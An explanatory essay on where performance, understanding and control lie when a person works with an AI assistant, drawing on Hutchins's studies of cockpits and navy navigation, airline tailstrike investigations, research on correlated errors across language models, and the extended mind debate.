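# Where understanding and control reside when people and AI think together

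## What is a human-AI cognitive system, and where is its knowledge?

A human-AI cognitive system is a person and an AI system working on the same problem, together with the documents, screens and procedures they use to exchange information. The idea grew out of research on navy navigation crews and airline pilots that began in the 1980s. It matters for controlling AI because some people propose to keep humans in charge through augmentation, which means using AI to extend what a person can think or do rather than handing the task to the AI. Whether augmentation keeps humans in charge depends on how the person and the AI work together.

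An official in a town's transport office, for example, might have to recommend one of four companies to run the school buses. She gives an AI assistant the four bids and last year's complaints and asks for a comparison. The assistant returns a table and a draft recommendation that favors the second-cheapest bidder. She dislikes the paragraph on safety, so the assistant rewrites it. She asks about penalty clauses, and it adds a page on them. After forty minutes she has a recommendation under her name, and it is probably better than what she would have written alone in that time.

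That last remark concerns performance, meaning how good the result is and whether the pair did better than she would have done alone. It leaves open who understands the result. If a losing bidder appeals, she may be able to explain why late buses weighed more than price, or she may have to ask the assistant. It also leaves open who controlled the work, meaning who set the goal and the standards, chose each next step, decided when to stop and made the final judgment. She signed the recommendation, but the assistant chose the columns of the table and did not include one for the bidders' records with disabled pupils. Performance, understanding and control can occur in almost any combination. An official might understand every line of a bad recommendation, sign an excellent one that she could not defend, or fully understand the reasoning about options she had no part in choosing.

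### Distributed cognition and coupling

Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as a process spread over people, instruments and procedures, with the whole group as the unit of analysis. The theory owes most to Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. In 1984 he got permission to study how individuals think at work on the bridge of a navy ship, and after his first period at sea he realized how much of the thinking happened between them. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing the members, because so much depends on how the group organizes itself. He says a group can think better or worse than an individual, and in his computer simulations more communication did not always help.

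On this view, whether a process counts as thinking depends on how its parts work together, not on whether they are all inside a head. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) describe three ways the process can spread, and all three occur in the bus contract example. It can spread across people, as when the official asks a colleague in the legal department about penalties. It can spread between her mind and what is on the table in front of her. It can also spread over time, as when the headings somebody chose for last year's report shape what she looks for in this one.

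None of this means that the group is always the right thing to study. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, holds that researchers should not fix the boundary in advance, and that for some questions the skin of one person is exactly where it belongs. The point is useful here. For performance the sensible unit is the official plus the assistant, since the draft came out of both. For understanding it may not be. The appeal panel will put its questions to her, and a pair that could answer them between them is little help if she is the only half in the room. (The extended mind, a philosophical thesis that Hutchins (2013) relates to distributed cognition, raises the further question of whether a tool can be part of a person's mind.)

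A representation is anything that carries information in such a system: a dial setting, a spoken number, a draft, a memory. Coupling is how closely and continuously a person's thinking and a tool's output depend on each other. Hollan and colleagues give the example of a blind person's cane, which has become part of how its user perceives the world. A timetable that someone consults once a week is loosely coupled to that person's thinking, while an assistant that proposes the rest of each sentence as the official types is closely coupled to the official's. Close coupling does not by itself settle who is in charge, since the person using the cane still decides where to walk.

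### How an MD-80 cockpit keeps its landing speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes one small task that the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, does on every approach. He was a licensed commercial pilot and had watched more than a hundred airline flights from the cockpit, but his account is stylized. He based it on an airline's operations manual and his general experience rather than on one particular flight.

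A wing shaped for fast flight cannot hold an airliner up at low speed. As the airplane slows to land, the crew therefore extend panels called slats and flaps, in stages, from the front and rear edges of the wing. Each stage has a minimum safe speed. Below it, the airplane comes too close to a stall, in which the wing loses its lift and the airplane drops. Fast air strains the panels, so the crew should not extend them all early. They must match the wing's shape to the airplane's speed fairly precisely, and the right speeds change with the airplane's weight.

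In Hutchins's example, the pilot who is not flying checks the weight readout about half an hour before landing, while there is still little to do. It shows 121,600 pounds. The pilot opens a booklet that has a card for every 2,000 pounds and turns to the one for 122,000. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots for the bare wing, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40. The pilot finds these speeds by matching one number to another, without calculating anything. Because the weight and the speeds are on the same card, picking the right weight also gives the right speeds, and anyone who doubts them later can check the card against the weight readout a few inches above.

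The same pilot leaves the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the other pilot repeats them. Each then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128. The speeds were briefly present in speech, and they are now on the card, on both dials and, in some form, in both pilots' memories.

When the airplane slows, ten or fifteen minutes later, neither pilot has to recall the numbers. As the needle nears the marker at 227, the pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", the setting that extends the slats. The other pilot checks the speed and moves a handle to the label that matches the call. Close to the ground, an orange marker shows the target speed. Its base covers about ten knots of the scale, so a pilot can tell whether the airplane is within five knots of the target by checking whether the needle points at any part of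 the base. Pilots found this use themselves, and nobody had designed the base for it. An engineer who wrote the specification for a Boeing version of the dial told Hutchins that the specification did not give the base's width.

Hutchins thinks the markers change the pilot's task rather than improve the pilot's memory, although most people would call them a memory aid. Instead of remembering a speed, reading the needle's position as a number and comparing the two, the pilot judges whether the needle is near a marker, which is easier. "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds," he writes. The cockpit remembers the speeds, in the sense that the crew create a lasting record in it that later organizes what they do.

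A rule of thumb among ship's navigators, which Hutchins also describes, involves the same trade. To find a ship's speed in knots, the navigator takes the number of yards it covers in three minutes and drops the last two digits, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile. A navigator could use the rule for a whole career and get the right answers without doing any division or understanding why the rule works.

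In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins calls it a category error to attribute abilities to something inside a person when they belong to the person working with other people and things. A manager who judged the bus official's analytical skill by her recommendation would be making this error.

Still, Hutchins infers his claim about pilots' memory from how the task is structured, and the paper does not measure it by testing pilots with and without markers. He allows that reading, speaking and setting the speeds may leave a lasting memory in both pilots, but says he cannot tell how good or durable it is. He needs only the weaker claim that the crew can match the wing configuration to the speed without relying on that memory.

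Better evidence that the dial helped pilots think came when manufacturers replaced it. According to Hollan and colleagues, the new digital cockpits of Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker showed airspeed on a moving tape, and the designers inadvertently dropped the features of the round dial that pilots had been using. Pilots rarely think of speed as a number. They look at where the needle lies among regions of the dial that they have learned to see as meaning "slats out" or "danger". The tape also showed the airspeed, but pilots had to do a different task to use it. For the 737-700, Boeing went back to a picture of the old dial on a digital screen.

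In the cockpit, too, performance, understanding and control lie in different places, and this does no harm. The whole arrangement matches the wing to the speed. The pilots need not know why a speed is 227 and not 215, because the people who worked out the tables knew. The pilots must already know what each region of the dial means for the wing, because the dial has no permanent labels for the regions. They also call every setting, but regulators and the airline have fixed nearly all of the procedure in advance, which limits the pilots' control. The card lists the speeds for landing but has no part in the decision to land.

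### The gyrocompass failure on the USS Palau

Everyone in the cockpit could have looked up the procedure, but in the other famous case in this literature, the crew had to work one out. Hutchins was on the bridge of a navy helicopter carrier with a video camera when its main gyrocompass failed in a narrow channel. He gave the ship the pseudonym USS Palau.

*Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how, on an ordinary day, a team of up to ten people works out a ship's position every three minutes. Together, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and report the direction of each over an intercom. A recorder writes the directions down and repeats them to a plotter, who draws a line on the chart through each landmark. The ship should be where the three lines cross. In practice the lines form a triangle, and a large triangle means that something went wrong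 between the sightings and the chart. Senior members may have an overview of the work, but no one is ever aware of everything going on in it.

The gyrocompass had let the sailors read true directions straight off their instruments. Once it failed they could measure only the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark, and somebody had to add the ship's own heading from a magnetic compass, with two corrections. Hutchins gives the sum as

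TB = C + D + V + RB

where TB is the true bearing of the landmark, C the compass heading, D the deviation (the error that the ship's own magnetism causes, which changes with the heading), V the variation (the local gap between magnetic and true north) and RB the relative bearing, measured from the bow. With invented figures: a compass heading of 225 degrees, a deviation of 3, a variation of 14 and a relative bearing of 238 make 480, which is 120 degrees once one takes off the full circle. Leave out the deviation and the answer is 117. Over a distance of one nautical mile, three degrees puts the line about a hundred yards out.

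The crew left the magnetic compass's deviation out of their calculations. While plotting thirty-eight lines, they tried several versions of the sum without it, and the plotter complained of monstrous triangles. He checked the lines and found no cause. Then he began sliding his plotting tool about on the chart to see what would make the triangle smaller, and a slight clockwise turn worked for two of the landmarks. As he set the tool for the third, he drew a sharp breath and went to look at the table of deviations beside the compass. He came back saying "add three to everything", and the redrawn triangle was small. A clockwise turn corresponds to a larger number on the tool's scale, and Hutchins suggests that feeling the turn while seeing the scale gave the plotter the idea, though he marks that part of his account as speculation.

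During that minute, the bearing timer asked the plotter whether they were adding three because they were taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, they were adding three because the ship was on a southwest heading. The timer could have kept adding three correctly while misunderstanding why, at least until the ship turned and the deviation changed.

The equation also does not determine who should do which part of the sum. At any moment C, D and V are the same for all three landmarks, so one person could total them once and another could add each relative bearing. This takes five additions per position, while doing the full sum for every landmark takes nine. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) reports that the team reached a stable arrangement after a "rather chaotic" search through ways of calculating and ways of sharing the work. Some of what the team did came from conscious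 reflection, but Hutchins argues that the division of mental labor arose without it, as each person adjusted to what looked like a local demand and the adjustments fitted together. By his account, the organization reached the solution before the participants, who may have learned it afterwards.

Part of the knowledge of the new procedure had always been in a table on the wall. The table did no good for thirty-eight lines because nobody had used it in the calculation, which is a reason to be wary of saying that a group "knows" whatever is written down within its reach. Another part was in the plotter's head, from the moment of the sharp breath. Several crew members probably shared some of it, since they moved through one another's jobs. Hutchins attributed the team's robustness to that overlap, according to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*. The division of labor, though, worked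 before anyone could have described it. For a while it existed only in who passed which number to whom.

Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admired Hutchins's description of the bridge but objected that it would lose nothing without the talk of computation and cognitive properties, and that sociologists had been explaining how people coordinate their work for decades. The objection has force for the Palau, where "The organization discovered the solution" sounds like a finding about a mind but means only that a workable pattern arose without a plan. The airspeed tapes are a better defense of the cognitive vocabulary. If the designers had asked what the dial did for the pilots' thinking, they would have learned what they were about to discard, which a description of who reported to whom would not have shown them. The vocabulary is useful where it identifies which task a tool leaves to the person,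 and using it does not require believing that a cockpit has a mind.

The Palau may also offer a warning for offices, though it is only one incident on one ship. A person and an AI can drift into a division of labor, just as a crew can. The bus official never decided that the assistant would choose the headings of her comparison. It chose them the first time, the result was fine, and she worked from there, so part of the control passed to the assistant.

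### When the instrument is a language model

A speed card holds a few numbers that no crew ever changes. The official's assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. It wrote her draft when she asked, and may write a different one if she asks again tomorrow. The pilots' card shows the weight used and the resulting speeds side by side, so it also serves as a record of the earlier decision. The official's draft gives a recommendation and some reasons, but leaves out much of what shaped it, including what the model passed over in the bids.

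The assistant also restates the problem. She had asked which bid offered the best value, and the assistant's draft treated value as price weighed against punctuality. That is a reasonable reading, but it is a choice of standard, and the assistant made it during execution, meaning the carrying out of a step such as searching, drafting or calculating. A pilot who looks up a landing speed on the card does not get back a new view of what a good landing is, so the pilot can hand over execution and be fairly sure of having handed over nothing else.

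A language model also differs from an airspeed indicator in how it responds. The needle falls when the pilot pulls back the throttles, but the scale stays fixed, and 152 means the same thing throughout the approach. A conversation with a language model closely couples the person and the model through the content of the decision, and the terms themselves can change. The official writes "reliable", the assistant rephrases this as "few late arrivals", and her next question is about late arrivals. By the sixth exchange, neither she nor anyone reading the conversation may be able to tell where the criterion came from.

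Because of this two-way exchange, Davis (2026) proposes in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* that researchers study the interaction itself as it unfolds and treat future AI systems as coupled participants in it. Most evaluation now looks only at a model's outputs. The proposal is conceptual and focuses mainly on creative work, such as drawing with an AI partner. Studying the interaction would reveal the drift from "reliable" to "few late arrivals", which the finished recommendation hides. But because this approach looks at both parties together, it could find that they adapted well to each other even if the official understood very little. Her understanding of the grounds for the recommendation and her say over the standards would need to be assessed separately.

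Those questions are harder to answer than they were on the bridge. The plotter could look at the deviation table, see the correction and the heading it applied to, and explain both to a puzzled colleague. The assistant's draft comes from a vast array of numbers adjusted by training, and no official could look through them and find why late buses outweighed price. The official can ask the assistant, but it will generate more text, which may or may not describe what produced the draft. Or she can go back to the four bids and work out for herself whether the recommendation follows from them, which means doing much of the reading she had hoped to avoid.

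## How are errors caught, and what changes when a computer takes over a step?

The official would not have to reread all four bids if her way of working made errors in a draft easy to notice. Navy navigation teams do work that way. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins describe teams they watched and recorded aboard several ships. Every team did its job satisfactorily, but error rates were surprisingly high. The sailors noticed and corrected virtually all of the errors among themselves, so an officer who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected how many there had been.

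The paper gives no error counts, and any count would miss errors that neither the sailors nor the researchers noticed. But it gives a good reason to expect many. Experienced sailors keep leaving, and the novices who replace them can learn to work together only by doing so on a moving ship. Such a team cannot prevent all its mistakes, so it has to be good at finding them.

### Four conditions for noticing an error

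Seifert and Hutchins name four things a person needs in order to notice an error. The first is access, which means being able to see or hear the mistaken action or some trace of it. The second is knowledge of the process, or at least an expectation about the result, because otherwise nothing will look out of place. The third is attention. The fourth is a suitable perspective, since people who use the same number for different purposes notice different errors in it.

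The three-bearing fix, which the Palau's team also used, helps with several of these. Two bearings are enough to place a ship, because their lines cross at one point on the chart. But the lines still cross if one bearing is ten degrees off, and the wrong point looks like any other position. With a third bearing, a bad line misses the point where the other two cross, and the triangle formed by the three lines grows. The plotter can then see that there is an error without knowing where the ship is.

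The sailor who reports a bearing may think of it as three digits on a scale, but the plotter also has to turn those digits back into a direction. Seifert and Hutchins found that sailors often passed on readings they could have recognized as wrong had they thought of them as directions. The researchers suggest showing the sailor the full circle of the compass as a reminder of where each number points. However, they note that someone who knows roughly what a reading should be may start to see the reading they expect.

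Sailors gain the knowledge to catch errors partly through the order in which they move up. They begin by taking bearings and go on to recording and plotting them, the same order in which the data moves, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Nobody seems to have planned this, but it helps the team both notice errors and work out what caused them. At noon one day, with the ship already west of the harbor, someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice marked a spot four hours' sailing from the harbor. A more experienced sailor saw that the trip home from there would take all four hours. If the ship was one hour out, for example, it could sail west for only another hour and a half, because the trip home would then take two and a half hours. The experienced sailor could correct the novice because he could reconstruct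 the novice's reasoning.

Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the team and judges its results but does none of the computing. This leaves the evaluator with enough attention to check whether the plotted position fits the ship's surroundings. But the team loses a skilled worker, and the evaluator often finds an error much later than someone involved in the calculation would have.

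### How a wrong weight passed every check on Emirates flight 407

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai. *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes what happened. The airplane's flight computer showed a take-off weight of 361.9 tonnes. The crew meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9 into a laptop, which would calculate the take-off speeds and the engine setting. The first officer typed 262.9, probably by hitting the 2 key instead of the 3 beside it. For that weight, the laptop gave 145 knots as the speed for raising the nose, when the correct speed was 161.

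He then copied the weight and the results onto the flight plan. A temperature that controls how far the engines run below full thrust looked high to him, and he meant to look into it. But other tasks distracted him, and he believed later checks would show whether the figure was wrong.

The airline's procedures contained five checks meant to catch a wrong weight. For one of them, the captain took the laptop and silently went over the entries. The wrong number was in front of him, but he later recalled being distracted. The first officer was reading a departure clearance back to air traffic control, and both pilots replied to a remark from somebody else in the cockpit. The two pilots should then have compared aloud the weights in the laptop and the flight computer. The cockpit recording shows that they skipped this, probably because of the same distractions.

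Next the captain typed the speeds into the flight computer and read them out while the first officer compared them with the flight plan. Everything matched, and neither pilot had any sign of a mistake. This comparison was not one of the five checks, and it could not have caught the error because it did not include the weight and both sets of speeds had come from the laptop.

Each pilot was then supposed to compare the weight in the flight computer with the one on the flight plan, again in silence. The ATSB could not establish whether they did. It thought crews might see this check as a needless repeat of one they should have made a few minutes earlier, in which case this was another lapse of attention.

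The fourth check came closest to working. The first officer read 361.9 from the flight computer and turned to the flight plan, where he had written 262.9. He said "326.9", changed it at once to 362.9, and altered the first handwritten 2 to a 3. He had access to the error and was paying attention. But because he also knew the right weight, he mistook 262.9 for a copying slip, so he corrected the flight plan and left the calculation as it was. The captain heard two weights that agreed, so he no longer had access to the discrepancy.

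The last check used "green dot" speed, which depends only on weight and altitude. The flight computer gave 265 knots and the laptop had given 225, though the two should have been within 2 knots of each other. When the first officer read out 265, the captain hesitated and said "yes" instead of the standard "checked". The flight plan had no set place for the laptop's figure, so he may have been relying on memory. Both numbers also begin with 2 and end with 5. He may have expected any difference to be in the last digit, and he probably wasn't attending to the middle one, where they differed.

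A good sense of what the numbers should be might still have let the crew catch the error, but they lacked it. In the previous two months they had flown at weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and all four pilots on board had seen speeds similar to the wrong ones in the same type of airplane. The figures had become "just numbers" to them. Nobody seems to have considered whether 262.9 tonnes was a likely weight for a nearly full airplane with fuel for fourteen hours.

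One of the flight's two relief pilots, a captain who usually checked the take-off calculation himself, could have served as an evaluator. But that night the first officer was using the main laptop, and people in the cockpit were blocking the way to the spare.

The airplane accelerated too slowly, but it had no instrument to show this, and it felt to the crew like a heavy A340. When the first officer raised the nose, the tail struck the runway. The captain called for full thrust, and the airplane ran off the end of the runway, left the ground, and hit a light and several antennas before climbing away. The crew dumped fuel and landed safely. According to Ballard's *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport*, they discovered the wrong weight while preparing to land.

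The ATSB says that the laptop had turned an interactive process of consulting charts and tables into simple data entry and retrieval, which crews probably did with little conscious oversight. The laptop also returned a complete set of figures that were all correct for an airplane a hundred tonnes lighter. The figures therefore agreed with one another, unlike bearings on a chart, where a wrong one conflicts with the other two.

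Pilots can make this kind of mistake without the computer, too. A pilot who picks the wrong speed card in an MD-80 gets a consistent set of wrong speeds. The ATSB and a French laboratory reviewed earlier cases and found serious events of this sort at a rate of at least one a year over twenty years, involving many airlines and types of airplane. One, at Halifax in 2004, killed all seven crew of a cargo flight.

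### The Sydney tailstrike

Emirates responded by putting a second laptop in cockpits that lacked one and requiring each pilot to calculate the take-off figures independently. This would very likely have caught the error at Melbourne, but it does not protect against every error, as a Qantas crew found at Sydney in August 2014.

ATSB's *Data entry error and tailstrike involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZR* (2015) describes two pilots who each worked out the take-off weight and entered it into their own calculating tool. The correct weight was 76,400 kilograms. The captain, adding on a notepad, dropped the leading 1 from the fuel figure and got 66,400. The first officer added correctly but typed 66,400, probably hitting 6 instead of 7. When the pilots compared their results, they matched. The tail touched the runway on take-off and lost some paint.

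Two people can separately enter the same wrong figure. That is bad luck, but it is more likely than two people picking the same wrong number at random, because people tend to make similar slips, such as dropping a digit or hitting a neighboring key.

As one more protection for the crew, the flight computer separately calculated the weight from the fuel on board and the airplane's weight without fuel, then derived a reference speed from it. That speed was 149 knots, while the pilots' tools gave 139. Each pilot compared the two speeds silently, concentrating on the last digit, where they expected any difference to appear, and saw a 9 in both. The captain had also just set a different speed to 149, which may have made the number look right.

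In both accidents, the cockpit contained a figure unaffected by the mistake, which differed from the erroneous one by 40 knots at Melbourne and 10 knots at Sydney. The comparison between the two figures failed. The ATSB cites an observational study of airline operations in which crews detected less than half of their own errors, a far lower rate than Seifert and Hutchins describe on ships.

Such errors have continued. In July 2024 the crew of a LATAM Boeing 777 at Milan made a 100-tonne error in their calculation, and the tail struck the runway, FlightGlobal reports. Investigators blamed cursory cross-checks, according to Dubois's *LATAM 777 Tailstrike Due To Poor Pilot Cross-Check, Investigators Say*. Britain's accident investigators, the AAIB (2024), describe a cargo flight whose crew used the wrong load sheet, so the airplane was about 10 tonnes heavier than they thought. Two pilots could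 calculate separately and correctly from the same wrong sheet, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

A check is independent if it does not share the source, method or blind spots of what it checks. If work passes through three checks that each miss 10 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of errors get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

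If each check still misses 10 percent of errors, but 5 percent are invisible to all three, then 500 of the 10,000 errors always get through. Each check misses 1,000 errors in total, so it also misses 500 of the other 9,500, or about 5.3 percent. If those misses are independent, between one and two of the 9,500 get past all three checks (9,500 × 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053). In total, about 501 errors survive, or 5 percent, which is fifty times as many as before.

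Testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal the shared blind spot, because each check catches 90 percent of errors whether or not they share one. A fourth check with the same blind spot would stop about one more error. A check that missed 30 percent of errors of every kind, but didn't share the blind spot, would cut the 501 missed errors to about 150.

Even the three-bearing fix can miss an error. A missing compass correction turns all three lines by the same angle. Usually this makes the triangle larger, which is how the plotter on the Palau found the missing deviation. But if the ship is on the circle that passes through the three landmarks, the turned lines still meet at a single point elsewhere on that circle, and the plotter would see a perfect fix in the wrong place. This happens because turning all the lines equally does not change the angles between them, and every point on that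 stretch of the circle gives the same angles.

### One person and one language model

In the bus contract example, one language model wrote the draft, and the official might also ask it to explain and review the draft. Suppose the second-cheapest company bids $1.2 million a year but adds a fuel surcharge of 8 percent in an annex. The real price is $1.296 million, more than the third company's $1.25 million. The model misses the annex and puts $1.2 million in the table.

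The recommendation then depends on the $1.2 million price. If she asks why this company came out ahead, the explanation will probably cite that price. If she asks for a review, the assistant may compare the draft with the table and correctly report that they agree. The draft, explanation and review are then consistent with one another, just as the laptop's speeds were at Melbourne.

She has access to the error in the sense that the annex is somewhere in the files. But she is working from the table, which shows no trace of what the assistant passed over. Her knowledge may be good, especially if she remembers paying for fuel last year. It covers bus contracts, however, and not the way a language model reads them. The experienced sailor could work out how the novice had gone wrong because he knew the task and how a beginner was likely to approach it. The official has never produced a comparison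 in the way the assistant does, and cannot easily guess where it is likely to slip. (If the assistant makes every comparison from now on, her successor may never have made one at all.)

She may struggle to pay close attention, because a polished draft gives her few reasons to stop and because she may assume, as the first officer did, that a later check will find anything serious. Her best asset is her perspective, since she will have to defend the decision to an appeal panel and deal with the buses in January. That lets her ask questions that would never come up from checking the draft against its own table. She could also act as the evaluator, but a ship's evaluator watches the whole process, while she sees mostly its results.

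Asking the same model again can still help, because some of its errors vary from one attempt to the next. In a new conversation with the bids attached again, it may read the annex properly. Asking again will not help with an error that the model makes every time.

### Does a second model help?

An obvious remedy is to have a different company's model review the draft. How much that helps depends on whether different models make different mistakes, which several groups measured in 2025 and 2026.

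*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random picking. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more alike.

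Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that accounts for each model's own habits in choosing wrong answers. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT and Claude models still seemed to share some errors and were confident in them, though the sample is small and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant. All four models tested got six of the questions wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

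Shared errors make voting less useful. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. The nine models came from seven families and judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The formula is

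effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of their quality would have been right on 99.99 percent. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators is 5.8 effective votes, although the comparison flatters people, because the majority of the annotators defined the right answer. The panel included models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old.

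*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. The similarity to the 5 percent in the arithmetic above is a coincidence, but the effect is the same. No method of choosing among the models' answers can be right on more than 94.8 percent of those problems. Chen also proves that the usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, cannot reveal this limit. An estimate based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on only about 2 percent of the problems. With just 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

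The official, however, would not be holding a vote. She would use the second model as an alarm, and look into the matter herself if it disagreed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied something closer to this, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. The dangerous case is the one where both accept a false claim. Its frequency among false claims is

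FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independent errors would give, and the second is the extra from errors that go together.

Suppose that each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. With no correlation, 4 percent of false claims would be accepted by both. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 between models of different families. The formula then gives 9.8 percent for models of the same family and 8.2 percent for models of different families, so switching to another family helps only a little. Halving both models' error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower the same-family figure to 4.2 percent.

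The measured benefit was smaller still. The figure fell from 9.8 percent within families to 8.9 percent across them, and with another way of reading the models' verdicts it got slightly worse, rising from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. These verdicts came from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. The models' own yes-or-no answers shared more errors. Disagreement between two models exposed roughly 40 percent of the more accurate one's errors, so it is a useful warning but misses most of them. The models were all openly available, some were small, and they answered without reasoning first, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over to a current commercial assistant. Errors might also be more alike when one model reviews another's draft, which the experiment did not test.

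Gorbett and colleagues also tried a check that, somewhat like the navigators' triangle, can reveal an error to someone who does not know the answer. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, and if two models both do this, neither contradiction nor disagreement reveals the error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset.

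So a second assistant is worth consulting on the bus contract mainly because it might disagree. If it reads the annex and puts the price at $1.296 million, the official has a reason to open the bid and check. If it also says $1.2 million, she has learned less than the agreement suggests. And if she never uploaded the annex, both assistants may work without error from the same incomplete bid. The colleague who pays the bus company's invoices, and has seen a fuel surcharge on every one, might notice the low price at once.

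## Does solving a problem with AI mean understanding the solution?

The colleague who pays the bus company's invoices would notice the low price because she knows how the company charges. The official has the same information in an annex, and her assistant might find it in seconds if she thought to ask. How much this difference matters depends partly on whether a tool can be part of a person's mind. If it can, the official might know, or even understand, things that only her assistant has worked out.

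### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument that a tool can be part of a mind. It starts with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Most people would call this thinking if a brain implant turned the shape, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason not to call it thinking when a button does.

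Gertler, another philosopher, separates this claim about mental work from a second, more contentious claim about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. In their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person does, and information outside the skull can play that role.

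Only some of the information a person can look up counts as a belief. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did, but Clark and Chalmers were not sure that a belief needs this fourth feature. A guidebook that Otto opened once would not count, and they expected that for most people the internet would not either.

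An assistant that the official keeps open all day comes closer. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalized AI, as long as the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. His *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) treats building such hybrid thinking systems as basic human nature. He also worries, according to New Scientist, that people who extend themselves into online services become vulnerable if those services fail.

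Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a process does not make something part of it. Rain on a windshield changes how a driver steers, but nobody would call the rain part of the driver's mind. This is a good answer to the argument that a tool must be part of the thinking because it affects the thinking at every step. Clark and Chalmers come close to making that argument about coupled systems in general when they point out that removing the outside part lowers performance just as removing part of the brain would. But in Otto's case they can reply that the notebook counts because its entries do the job of beliefs, which rain does not. Critics can still dispute that the jobs are the same, for instance because ink has meaning only through the way people read it, while a memory does not seem to need a reader.

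The philosopher of science Ronald Giere took a middle position, that cognition can be distributed across people and instruments but only people have knowledge. In an observatory, a mirror, a detector, some software and several teams may all contribute to measuring the distance to a galaxy, and it is reasonable to study them as one cognitive system. Even so, only the astronomers know the distance. However, the measurement may rest on so many specialists' work that no astronomer could justify all of it. One could then say that knowledge is distributed too, or that each astronomer knows the distance partly on trust. The second answer is more plausible, since people know most things partly on trust, but it sets a fairly low standard for knowledge.

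The museum's address also contains nothing to understand, and Otto only has to walk to the right street. Suppose his notebook instead held a full analysis of the four bus bids. He could find the right page and read out a good reason for preferring the second-cheapest. But if someone asked what would change if that company dropped a route, he could answer only if the notebook had an entry for it. So a person can accept everything Clark and Chalmers claim about belief and still doubt that Otto understands the analysis. The official's case is harder to settle, because the assistant can answer the new question.

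### Accepting an answer automatically

Automatic endorsement helps make a tool part of the mind, but it also threatens human judgment. Human judgment means an assessment that a person makes on grounds they understand, and that would have changed the result if it had been different. If the official accepts a recommendation the way Otto accepts an address, she makes no assessment. The more automatically she accepts her assistant's recommendations, the less of her own judgment goes into the result.

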